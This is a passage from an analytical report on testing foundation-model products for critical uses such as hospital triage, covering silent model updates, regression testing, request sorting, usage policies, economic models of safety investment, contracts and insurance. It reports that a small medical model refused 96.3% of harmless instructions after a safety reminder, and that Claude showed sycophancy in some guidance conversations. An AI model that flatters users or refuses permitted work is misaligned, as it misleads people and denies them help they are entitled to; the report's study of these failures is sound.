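The two medical models scored the same as before on medical questions. Across the five models, the refusal rate on 1,000 harmless everyday instructions changed by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points. These are good results for a repair that needs so few resources, but the medical Llama still answered more than one in ten harmful medical requests. The researchers also had to tune the strength of the edit for each model. And everyday instructions include few of the borderline cases that a clinic would see.

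Any repair changes the model again, so the builder has to test the repaired version too. Nakao and Takemoto found that even a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly can cause new problems. The reminder cut the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models from 90.1% to 84.6%, but it raised the share of harmless instructions that the small MedGemma model refused from 7% to 96.3%, which would make the robot useless.

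### Updates the builder did not make

A builder that never fine-tunes still relies on a model that another company can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine developers disclose about such changes. Customers usually call a model by name over the internet, and the developer can put a newer version behind the same name. For example, "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, but the model behind it has gone through several versions.

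| What the developer offers | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Documentation of versions that a customer can fix in place | 5 |
| A public list of which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the model in use is the one in the safety report | 0 |

The first precaution for the triage tool is to call a fixed version of the model. Otherwise, nobody can say which model the hospital's test results describe. But a fixed version doesn't prevent configuration drift, since the developer can still change the filters, the hidden instructions or the routing of requests between models. Companies that host other developers' models may also compress them to save money, and Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts disclose this incompletely. Their study covers only public information, so it would miss any better terms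 that large customers get in private contracts.

Small customers need such terms too. Ideally, the notice clause that Hall Render recommends would cover filters and routing as well as weights, and would require the developer to keep the old version running until the builder had finished testing the new one. How long testing takes depends on the product. One hospital would need 250 days of shadow deployment to see 1,000 emergencies, so 90 days' notice would be too short, though three such hospitals together could see that many in 83 days. The contract should also give the builder a clear right to test, since six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage evaluation.

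Developers eventually retire fixed versions of a model, and the builder then has to move to another. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual comparison of several versions of Claude on programming tasks. Functions for databases and logins mostly kept working, but tasks that required data in a fixed format often failed. One version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. A database function from one version passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the developer may have changed the model without announcing it, but the model may also have just answered differently the second time.

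Builders can detect such changes with regression tests, which put the same stored cases to the old and new versions. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of how much has changed:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here g is the outcome a version produces for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. In triage, the outcome could be the urgency level. D is the share of requests whose outcome differs between version t and the next. A high D isn't necessarily bad, because the new version may be correcting old mistakes, but the builder can use the changed outcomes to find which cases to inspect. D doesn't count changes in the content of an answer if the outcome stays the same.

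Random variation also contributes to D, so the builder should first run the old version twice on the same cases. If those two runs differ on 2% of cases and the old and new versions differ on 3%, most of the apparent change is probably noise.

*RADE* recommends testing every update on fresh cases as well as the stored ones. *AI Assurance* (2026) adds that regression tests should run continuously, not only at release, because an undisclosed change produces no error message. It gives the example of a travel assistant that gradually stops following an instruction to list non-stop flights first, and nobody notices for weeks. For medical products and other regulated software, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a significant change in behaviour may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator, even if the builder hasn't changed its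 own code.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The repeated benchmarking that the FDA is considering could reveal what an update changed, but applying to the regulator again for each update would be slow. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve some future changes together with the device, under a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests and pass marks it will apply to each, and the risks and benefits. It can later make these changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

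Such plans work best for changes that the manufacturer controls, such as retraining a model every year on new scans. A new foundation model is harder to include, because the manufacturer can't describe a model that its developer hasn't built yet. The plan could instead list the tests that any replacement must pass before it reaches patients. The FDA would then be approving a standard of performance rather than a particular change, so it would need more confidence in the tests. The manufacturer would also need a fixed version to fall back on, because it can't test a new model before release if the developer can replace the old one at any time.

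### Which changes call for which tests

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosing a change or evaluating the system again: a change in its capabilities, a change in its behaviour, and a change to one of its components. A builder could combine the last two. The component that changed would determine the minimum set of tests, and the behaviour in those tests would determine whether to do more. For the triage tool, the rule might look like this:

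| Change | Evidence that still holds | Minimum re-test |
|---|---|---|
| None for three months | Earlier results, if patients and staff are similar | The stored cases and a sample of recent conversations |
| New prompt, filter or tool | The developer's results for the model | The stored cases, plus fresh cases that involve the change |
| New version of the same model | Tests of parts that don't depend on the model | The stored cases, fresh cases, and shadow deployment if urgency levels shift |
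| Fine-tuning, however little | The developer's results, but only as a guide to what to test | All of the above, plus tests of refusals and of untidy patient accounts, on the exact weights that will go into use |
| A different model | The requirements and the stored cases | The full benchmarks, shadow deployment, and a trial with nurses |

A builder that plans to change both the model and the prompt should first test the new model with the old prompt. *AI Assurance* rates changing both at once as the riskiest kind of change, because a failure could come from either one.

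Suppose the builder has stored 1,000 past emergencies and allows at most 12 misses, the pass mark for concluding with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 2%. The current version misses 8. The developer then announces a new version that assigns a different urgency level to 40 of the 1,000 patients. Clinicians can start with those 40, which takes a little over 3 hours at five minutes each, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. The new version catches 5 of the 8 emergencies that the old one missed, but misses 11 others. The total is now 8 − 5 + 11 = 14, so the new version fails, although it changed only 4% of the answers. The builder stays on the old version while it looks for a remedy. It would also run non-emergency cases to count false alarms.

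The stored cases become less informative each time the builder uses them to choose between versions. Even with fresh cases, a version that misses 2% of emergencies has about a 4% chance of passing. If the builder tried ten such versions, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is about a third. The builder should therefore use the stored cases to find problems and reserve some unused emergency cases for the final decision.

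The streaming service can ignore most of this, because viewers will soon complain if a new version suggests worse films. The exception is fine-tuning, which may change how the model responds to requests unrelated to films. A basic check takes little effort. If the model failed to refuse 11.8% of harmful requests, as Gemma did after fine-tuning on medical data, a test with 30 such requests would reveal at least one failure 98% of the time.

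## Whether critical uses can be recognised

The streaming service needs only a basic check because nearly all its users' requests concern films. The maker of the triage tool knows that any request it receives may be urgent. A general chatbot receives both kinds through the same text box, so somebody has to tell them apart before treating them differently. The companies that develop the models behind the best-known chatbots also build and operate those chatbots, so they can't leave the sorting to a separate product builder or operator.

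### What people ask

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). In January 2026, health accounted for over 5% of all ChatGPT messages, and seven in ten US health conversations took place outside clinic hours (OpenAI, *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, 2026).

Independent surveys also find that asking chatbots about health is common. In a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 29% of adults said they asked AI chatbots for health advice at least monthly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health*. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they couldn't. A wrong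 answer is more dangerous for these people because they may never see a doctor who could correct it.

In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot by purpose. About 40% sought general information, and nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. The researchers consider that last share a lower bound, because many of the "general" questions were about a specific treatment or disease. Someone who asks how a blood thinner works may have just been prescribed one. One in seven of the personal conversations was about someone else, such as a child or a parent, and the user may not have known all the symptoms.

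People also bring legal and financial problems to chatbots. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of conversations, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 27% were about health and 11% about personal finance. The high-stakes questions included medication doses, infant care and immigration.

A Stanford laboratory rated the stakes in a sample of about 250,000 Claude conversations. Among those that contained a task to act on, 12% were high-stakes and another 44% were consequential, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. For legal and financial guidance, the high-stakes share was nearly a quarter. In Anthropic's data on agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The studies counted different things, but the gap shows how much the size of the critical group depends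 on its definition.

### What the maker says the product is for

The simplest way to tell critical uses from trivial ones is by the maker's stated purpose. This works for the triage tool and the film feature, but much less well for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described the health feature launched in January 2026 as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Yet it helps users understand recent test results from their medical records, and a person who asks what an abnormal result means wants something close to a diagnosis.

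An OpenAI executive said that in the company's evaluations, the latest models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoid needless referrals 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. That OpenAI measures this suggests people use the product for triage. Fierce Healthcare also reports that a Florida man is suing the company, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung.

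OpenAI at first gave health its own space within ChatGPT. Among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations happened outside it, often because a health question came up during another task, such as planning meals. OpenAI then let users connect their health information to all their conversations. This is more convenient, but testers can no longer treat the conversations in the health space as the only medical ones.

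### What the usage policies require

Developers also distinguish critical uses from others in the rules their customers must accept. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven areas where a recommendation can be high-risk, including law, medicine, hiring, and access to healthcare (including triage priority). A qualified person must review such a recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved.

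Anthropic's policy has separate rules for equipment that acts on a model's output without human approval. If a model controlled chlorine dosing, a qualified person would have to be able to stop the equipment at any time, and something independent of the model would have to enforce the dose limits, much as the mechanical limiter does at the water plant. An assistant that only reports on equipment is exempt from these rules, even if staff usually do what it suggests.

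OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit companies from offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine and critical infrastructure without human review.

Google goes further for developers who use its Gemini models through its programming interface. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) ban use in clinical practice and any use that needs clearance from a medical device regulator. The version dated March 2026 keeps both bans, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, an archived copy with a machine-written summary. The maker of the triage tool would have to get its model elsewhere or negotiate different terms.

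These clauses work best when a company builds a product for other people. They do little for someone who asks a chatbot about their own chest pain, because no professional reviews the answer before the patient sees it. When OpenAI introduced its clause on licensed advice in October 2025, its tools still answered medical and legal questions as before, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. The current wording covers "building or offering AI tools", which more clearly excludes people asking on their own behalf.

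The clauses also require human review, but they set no maximum error rate or minimum number of tests. A triage tool that missed one emergency in ten could still comply with Anthropic's policy if a nurse reviewed every decision it made.

Developers also need a way to find customers who break the rules. OpenAI once reviewed applications before release. According to its usage policy's changelog, in 2022 it stopped making companies wait for approval, then dropped registration and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Enforcing a usage policy therefore still depends partly on software that can recognise a critical use.

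### Sorting requests automatically

Such software could also send critical requests to a more heavily tested system. The following numbers are invented. Of a million requests, 1 in 1,000 is critical, which makes 1,000 in total. A classifier catches 95% of the critical requests and wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000. The second column shows the same classifier with a more cautious setting:

| | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | Catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% |
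|---|---|---|
| Critical requests caught | 950 | 990 |
| Critical requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 99,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Extra cost if a flagged request costs ten times as much | 19% | 91% |

With the first setting, about 21 of every 22 flags are false alarms, because harmless requests far outnumber critical ones. If another model answers the flagged requests, the false alarms use only computing time. If clinicians instead spend five minutes on each of the 20,930 flags, they need more than 1,700 hours. The cautious setting catches 40 more critical requests but raises 79,920 more false alarms, about 2,000 for each extra critical request.

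The missed requests also limit the benefit of testing the special system further. Suppose the ordinary system gives a dangerous answer to 1 critical request in 100, and the special one to 1 in 10,000. If 1,000 of a million requests are critical, they produce ten dangerous answers without sorting. With sorting they produce about 0.6, of which 0.5 come from the 50 missed requests. Reducing the special system's rate to 1 in 100,000 would lower the total only from 0.60 to 0.51, and demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 tests with no dangerous answer, instead of 30,000. The money would be better spent on the classifier or the ordinary system.

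This assumes the missed requests are no harder than the rest, which is optimistic. A patient who leaves out the worst symptom may mislead both the classifier and the model. If the 50 missed requests accounted for five of the original ten dangerous answers, sorting would only halve the total.

If critical requests are common, more of the flags are correct, but sorting saves less. The Stanford researchers rated 12% of requests high-stakes. At that rate, 87% of the first setting's flags would be correct, but it would send 13% of all requests to the special system and more than double the total cost.

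The usage studies show that software can sort conversations well enough for statistics. Costa-Gomes and colleagues had clinical scientists label a sample, and their labels agreed with the classifier's. Anthropic checked a small subset by hand and warns that its classifier may miscategorise conversations. But both studies sorted finished conversations, and a chatbot has to recognise a critical use before it answers, sometimes from the first message alone. In the transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, more than half of the first messages were incomplete.

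Some of what makes a request critical isn't in its text. Two people may ask the same question about a headache when one is seeing a doctor tomorrow and the other can't afford to see one. Other signals may help a little. Personal health questions are more common on phones than on desktop computers, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that chatbots could take the device into account.

### How a conversation becomes critical

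A request can also become critical gradually. Costa-Gomes and colleagues give "what does high cholesterol mean" as an example of a general question. The same user might mention their own test result, then the tablets they take and the pain in their legs, and finally ask whether to stop taking the tablets. Under Anthropic's policy, the first answer is exempt as general information, while advice to stop a medication is a high-risk recommendation. On the FDA's scale, the chatbot has moved from informing to directing action. The last message may be as short as "so should I stop?", which looks harmless to a classifier that processes it without the earlier messages.

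A good medical chatbot may speed up this shift from general to personal questions. OpenAI trains its models to ask for missing context, and in the study by Breda and colleagues, the symptom checkers that asked questions first were more accurate. But each question prompts the user to reveal something personal, and then a general answer is no longer enough.

The chatbot could check every message, but false alarms would then add up. If each harmless user message had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a conversation with 20 such messages would have a 33% chance of at least one.

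Answer quality can also change during a conversation. Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or praised users too readily. The rate was 9% in guidance conversations where users didn't push back and 18% where they did. A test of only first answers would miss this difference.

### When a trivial use does harm

Some requests are harmless for almost everyone but dangerous for a few. Choosing a restaurant is trivial unless the diner has a severe food allergy, and OpenAI gives dietary restrictions as a reason to let ChatGPT use health information in everyday conversations. Similarly, a calorie target that suits most people could harm someone with an eating disorder. Meal plans and calorie targets were the most common topic in Copilot's fitness and lifestyle category, making up 27% of those conversations. Anthropic's policy exempts nutrition education from its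 high-risk rules but prohibits content that promotes eating disorders.

Recommendation systems have contributed to serious harm. At the 2022 inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, the coroner found that online material about self-harm and depression had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. Algorithms had selected some of this material without her requesting it. The film feature does the same kind of job as those algorithms, which were not foundation models. It might keep suggesting films about suicide to a viewer who is already at risk.

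Other uses may do a little harm to many people. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, for example when Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. One such answer would rank near the bottom of any severity scale, but expected harm also depends on how many people are exposed, and millions ask for such advice. Nobody knows how large the total harm is, because transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

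A low average severity is therefore not enough reason to skip safety tests. The streaming service could leave most suggestions untested and still check what it suggests to a teenager who has just watched several films about self-harm.

### When imperfect sorting is worth it

None of this means that a developer should treat every request alike. In the invented example, sending flagged requests to a system that costs ten times as much raised total spending by 19%. The developer could instead spend 19% more on every request. If the harm from a request falls in inverse proportion to the money spent on it, the two options compare as follows:

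| Share of all harm that comes from critical requests | Harm prevented by sorting | Harm prevented by spending evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 44% | 16% |
| 10% | 10% | 16% |

Sorting does better if critical requests cause more than about 17% of the harm. A classifier can be worth using even when 95% of its flags are wrong, because it concentrates the extra money on 2% of requests, which include most of the dangerous ones. The advantage shrinks if the classifier misses the worst cases or the special system isn't much better than the ordinary one.

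The benefit of sorting requests can disappear entirely if the developer relies on the classifier and neglects the ordinary system. If the ordinary system began to fail on one critical request in five, the 50 missed requests would produce ten dangerous answers, as many as all 1,000 did without sorting. Improving the ordinary system protects against this. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) announced that GPT-5.5 Instant had become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. The model is available on the free plan, so the improvement also reaches people whose questions no classifier would have flagged.

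## Who has reason to pay for verification

A developer that improves its ordinary model pays the whole cost, but the benefits go to everyone who uses the model or builds on it. Each company in the AI supply chain also has some reason to leave the work to another. Two economic models of these incentives reach different conclusions about whether a rule that binds only product builders can make products less safe.

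Both models concern investment in safety in general. Applying them to verification assumes that testing leads to repairs, so that spending on tests makes a product somewhat safer. It also assumes that the developer's tests and the builder's can partly replace each other. That is true of a wrong dose the model has learned, which either company could find, but not of a hidden objective or of the way nurses use a triage tool. Finally, it assumes that either customers pay more for a safer product or accidents cost the builder money, and that a regulator can tell whether a product meets the minimum safety standard.

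### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between a developer and a product builder. In its simplest version, safety is the only thing they invest in:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the builder or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
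3. The developer brings the model to safety level x.
4. The builder raises the finished product to safety level y.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to y, and the companies split it as agreed.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. If the developer's share of the revenue is δ, the profits are

developer: δry − c₀x²

builder: (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

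Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the builder does best by adding 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. The developer also does best by investing 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

Now the regulator requires the builder to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies achieve anyway. If the developer invests nothing, the builder must supply the whole 0.49 or abandon the product. Supplying it leaves the builder a tiny profit, which is better than none. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs, so it stops investing, and safety falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. The table compares it with other rules, including a strict one on the builder alone, which follows from the same formulas:

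| Rule | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Builder must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Builder must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and builder 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The figures are based on a split that stays equal. In their own proof, Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split once they know the rule. The developer then takes 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, but final safety is still 0.49.

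A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 hardly matters. But with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, so a badly chosen rule could reduce the product's safety by almost a quarter.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic and each company gets some of the revenue, there is always some minimum safety requirement that lowers safety when it applies to the builder alone. Without a rule, the builder adds a fixed amount of safety, so a developer that does 0.1 less lowers final safety by 0.1 and loses revenue. Under the rule, the builder has to make up any shortfall below the minimum. If that minimum is just below what the companies would have reached anyway, the developer can do less, losing almost no revenue while saving a substantial part of its costs.

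The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer gets a larger share of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 games in which the companies invested in performance as well as safety, and they again found backfiring when the minimum was just below the safety level reached without regulation.

Strict rules work better. Requiring only the builder to reach a safety level of 1 doubles safety, but the developer takes all the profit. Requiring at least 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the builder achieves the same safety and leaves both companies better off than with no rule.

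The companies can't get this result by promising it to each other. If the developer invested 0.5 first, the builder would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1. The developer's profit would then be 0.125, less than it started with. A rule makes the builder's promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this might help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The FDA's proposals for medical devices resemble a minimum imposed on the builder alone, because the AI model's developer could choose whether to file anything. They would not necessarily backfire, because in this theoretical model a minimum backfires only if it is below the level the companies would have reached anyway. A demanding standard for triage would be above that level, but nobody can tell whether the FDA's standard would be until the agency sets it.

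### Many builders and one developer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) describes several competing companies that build on one developer's model. Accidents cost the companies money, through fines or lost reputation, while the developer earns only fees. The developer invests in safety first. Each company then negotiates its fee, does its own safety work and competes for customers.

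The effective safety of a builder's product is

k + n^ρ

where n is the developer's safety work and k is the builder's. Tsoy measures both in examples collected for safety training. For verification, one can think of them as test cases whose results lead to repairs. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's work carries over to the product. If ρ = 0.5, 100 of the developer's cases do as much good as 10 of the builder's own.

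Each builder has a target for effective safety, at which one more case would cost as much as it saves. This is the rule of equal marginal returns, applied to the builder's own profit. The builder does only the verification still needed to reach that target after the developer's work, and none if the developer has already reached it.

The developer's work therefore saves money for every builder at once, and the developer recovers part of the saving through its fees. That is why its return grows with the number of builders. Suppose there are 20 builders with a target of 12 each, ρ is 0.5, a case costs the same for everyone, and the developer's bargaining power gets it half of what each builder saves. With a flat subscription fee, the developer's gain from n cases is

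20 × ½ × √n − n

This is largest at n = 25. With 40 builders it would be largest at n = 100, so doubling the number of builders justifies four times the work, as long as the builders' target stays above 10.

The developer still does too little. The 20 builders and the developer would together gain most from 100 cases:

| | Developer chooses for itself | Best for all the companies together |
|---|---|---|
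| Developer's cases | 25 | 100 |
| Cases per builder | 7 | 2 |
| Total cases | 165 | 140 |
| Effective safety of each product | 12 | 12 |

The extra 75 cases would save the builders 100, but the developer would recover only half of that, so it would lose by doing them. The builders would willingly pay for the extra work together. But each negotiates separately, after the developer has already spent the money, and has no reason to compensate the developer in full. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that subsidizing the developer might help. The regulator could partly finance the subsidy by taxing the companies.

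In this example, the shortfall wastes money but doesn't make any product less safe, because builders make up the difference. With enough builders, the developer's work alone would exceed the builders' target, and a shortfall would also reduce safety.

Competition between builders has the opposite effect, because a builder whose product causes fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Builders therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

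### Why only one of the models backfires

In Tsoy's model, a safety minimum for builders never lowers safety. It changes nothing if it is below the level they already aim for, and if it is higher, they do more work and the developer does at least as much as before. A minimum for the developer doesn't lower safety either. Very strict rules can still do harm by making the AI model unprofitable to use or sell.

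Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to their quadratic costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining. The cost assumptions do matter, because the builder adds a fixed amount in the first model but aims for a fixed total in the second. In the second model, it therefore makes up for a developer's low effort even when no rule requires it.

But changing the timing of the bargain alone removes backfiring from the first model. The companies now negotiate a fee after the developer has invested, splitting the remaining gain equally, while the quadratic costs and single builder stay the same. The developer still invests 0.25. The builder now adds 0.5, because it no longer gives up half of any extra revenue, and the product reaches 0.75.

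Suppose the regulator then requires 0.74. If the developer invested nothing, the builder would have to spend 0.55 to comply, and the gain left to split would fall from 0.50 to 0.19. The developer's fee would fall too, cutting its profit from 0.19 to 0.10, so it keeps investing.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a model's price falls when it leaves buyers more testing to do. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers pay the published rates unless the parties agree otherwise. A large company may be able to negotiate a discount for a model that needs a lot of extra testing, which is roughly Tsoy's situation. A small device maker probably pays the listed price however much testing its product needs. Its only leverage is to switch to another developer, which would mean testing its product again.

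### What unequal stakes would change

Tsoy's main model gives every builder the same accident costs and leaves out catastrophic harm, so it doesn't describe a developer whose customers include both a streaming service and the maker of a triage tool. An appendix allows costs to differ, but it gives clear results only when every builder does some safety work or none does. With a mix of trivial and critical products, only some builders would do safety work.

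The two examples that follow extend the models to that case. They are reasoning from the formulas, and neither paper contains them.

The earlier example had a triage tool and 450 minor products. If accidents cost the triage tool's maker 50 times as much as they cost each minor builder, and harm is inversely proportional to effective safety, then a target of 2 for each minor builder implies a target of about 14 for the triage tool. With ρ = 0.5 and half the bargaining power, as before, the developer does best with about 60 cases, which are equivalent to 7.7 of a builder's own cases. This exceeds the minor builders' target, so they do no safety work, while the triage tool's maker adds about 6.4 to reach its target.

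Without the triage tool, the developer would test about 59 cases instead of 60. The tool is the most dangerous product, but it has almost no influence on how much testing is done, because nearly all the fees the developer can earn from better safety come from the minor products.

The calculation probably overstates the developer's contribution to triage. It assumes that the same testing is equally useful for every product, but a developer that tests for the benefit of 450 minor products will look for the faults that affect those products, and missed heart attacks are unlikely to be among them. The triage tool's maker could pay the developer separately for medical tests, if it were a large enough customer to be worth the developer's effort.

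The model by Laufer and colleagues shows a different risk, which is that a safety rule for one product can make others less safe. Suppose ten builders share one developer, whose costs are ten times as high as before, so that it again invests 0.25 without a rule. The regulator requires only the triage tool to reach a safety level of 0.7. The developer's income from that tool then no longer depends on how much it invests, so it bases its investment on the other nine products and lowers it to 0.225. The triage tool's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and that of the other nine products falls from 0.5 to 0.475.

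Given the stakes, this is a good trade. A minimum of 0.25 for the developer would avoid even the small loss.

Setting one minimum for every builder may be worse, because a level that is demanding for one product can be weak enough to reduce safety in another. In a theoretical example from Laufer and colleagues, with one developer and three builders in different fields, a minimum of 1.2 for the builders lowered safety in two of the three.

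Catastrophic harm can exceed everything a company has to lose, and neither model includes this limit. A device maker worth $10 million that might cause $100 million of harm has reason to act as though the harm were $10 million. If testing effort is proportional to the square root of harm, it would do about a third of the testing that the full harm justifies. Makers of critical products are often small, so even a law that made builders pay for all harm might not lead them to test enough.

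### Contracts that leave the testing to the customer

Standard contracts fit Tsoy's assumption that the builder, not the developer, bears the cost of accidents. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for checking that the model's outputs suit the customer's use, and for deciding where a person should review them. It provides its service "as is", without promising that outputs are accurate or that the service is fit for a particular purpose. Anthropic will defend customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but it offers no such protection if a wrong answer injures someone.

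The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement similarly makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs. It also requires the customer to cover OpenAI's costs when a third party brings a claim related to the customer's application. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower and mainly concerns customer-supplied data and breaches of Anthropic's policies.

Both companies generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though OpenAI's limit has exceptions, such as gross negligence. If the maker of the triage tool paid two cents each for a million answers in that period, the limit would be $20,000, less than the $50,000 of harm that a single bad answer did in the earlier example. A contract like this gives the developer very little direct reason to prevent that answer. Any stronger reason has to come from its reputation, the law or what customers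 will pay for a safer model.

OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites a study that found such promises in 17% of AI contracts, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary online software. Without such a promise, a builder that relies on a developer's published test results may have no claim if those results are wrong.

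Contracts can also shift the risk of an AI agent's errors onto the customer. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that if an agent approves a wrong payment, the customer may have to bear the whole loss even if it configured the agent correctly.

An injured patient hasn't signed any of these contracts. In Europe, the patient may be able to claim against the developer under the new Product Liability Directive. But an indemnity like OpenAI's could then require the builder to reimburse the developer, as far as the law permits.

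Tsoy finds that moving liability from builders to the developer, without increasing the total, does not affect safety, because the developer raises its fees. That conclusion holds only if the companies negotiate the fee and the builder's safety work together. A small builder that accepts standard terms negotiates neither, so moving liability might well change what the developer does.

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) proposes a division of liability that rewards testing. It concerns vendors that use AI to produce work, such as computer code, for a customer. The vendor would stay liable for a security flaw in the code it delivered and tested. The customer would bear the risk if it used the code in an untested setting or changed it without retesting it.

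The same principle would suit a foundation model. The developer would pay for the harm from a wrong dose that its medical tests should have caught, and a builder would pay if it fine-tuned the model without re-testing it. The companies would need to agree on what the developer had tested, so the developer would have to share more about its testing than many developers do now.

### Insurers are mostly pulling back

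Insurance could give companies another reason to test. If an insurer charged less to cover a well-tested product, the savings would offset part of the cost of testing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that insurers reward customers who adopt robust safety standards for AI agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes how insurers could go further by auditing AI systems themselves and refusing to cover unsafe designs.

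Insurers, however, have to know which products are safer, and *Operational Agency* notes that AI systems are so opaque and unpredictable that setting accurate prices is nearly impossible. An insurer that charges everyone the same can even make accidents more likely, because an insured company loses less in an accident and has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. For this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors a narrow, deep insurance mandate for frontier AI over a broad, shallow one.

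For now, many US insurers are excluding AI instead of pricing it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients haven't checked their cover. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. No product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer was available to replace the lost cover. Most insurers' policies don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), so a claim could end in a dispute.

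An insurance exclusion has mixed effects on testing. A builder that knows it has no cover has a reason to test more, because it will bear any loss itself, at least up to the value of the company. A builder whose policy is silent may assume it has cover and test less, while its insurer, which hasn't charged for the risk, asks for no evidence of safety.

Customers then have to worry about whether a supplier could pay. *AI Insurance Gap*, by the US law firm Honigman, asks what a vendor's promise to compensate its customers is worth without adequate insurance. A hospital that buys a triage tool from a small company should ask the same question. If the promise is worth little, the hospital has a reason to demand test results before it buys, or to run its own tests.

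Brundage and colleagues expect that if companies knew which of their AI risks were uninsured, builders would have a financial reason to prefer audited models, which would give developers a reason to pay for audits. This seems plausible where builders can choose among several developers and see what the auditors found. It would have little effect where a builder's product already depends on one model.

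### What spending could reveal

Spending data would be the best test of the two economic models, but there seem to be no public figures that separate verification from companies' other safety work.

Researchers could collect better evidence as the EU's AI Act takes effect, because it already binds developers but mostly won't bind builders of high-risk products until December 2027. If developers cut back their testing for high-risk uses as that date approaches, leaving it to builders who will soon be required to test, that would support Laufer and colleagues. If builders' spending on testing rises and developers' doesn't fall, that would favour Tsoy. To find out which happens, someone would need to start recording both groups' spending before the builders' duties take effect.
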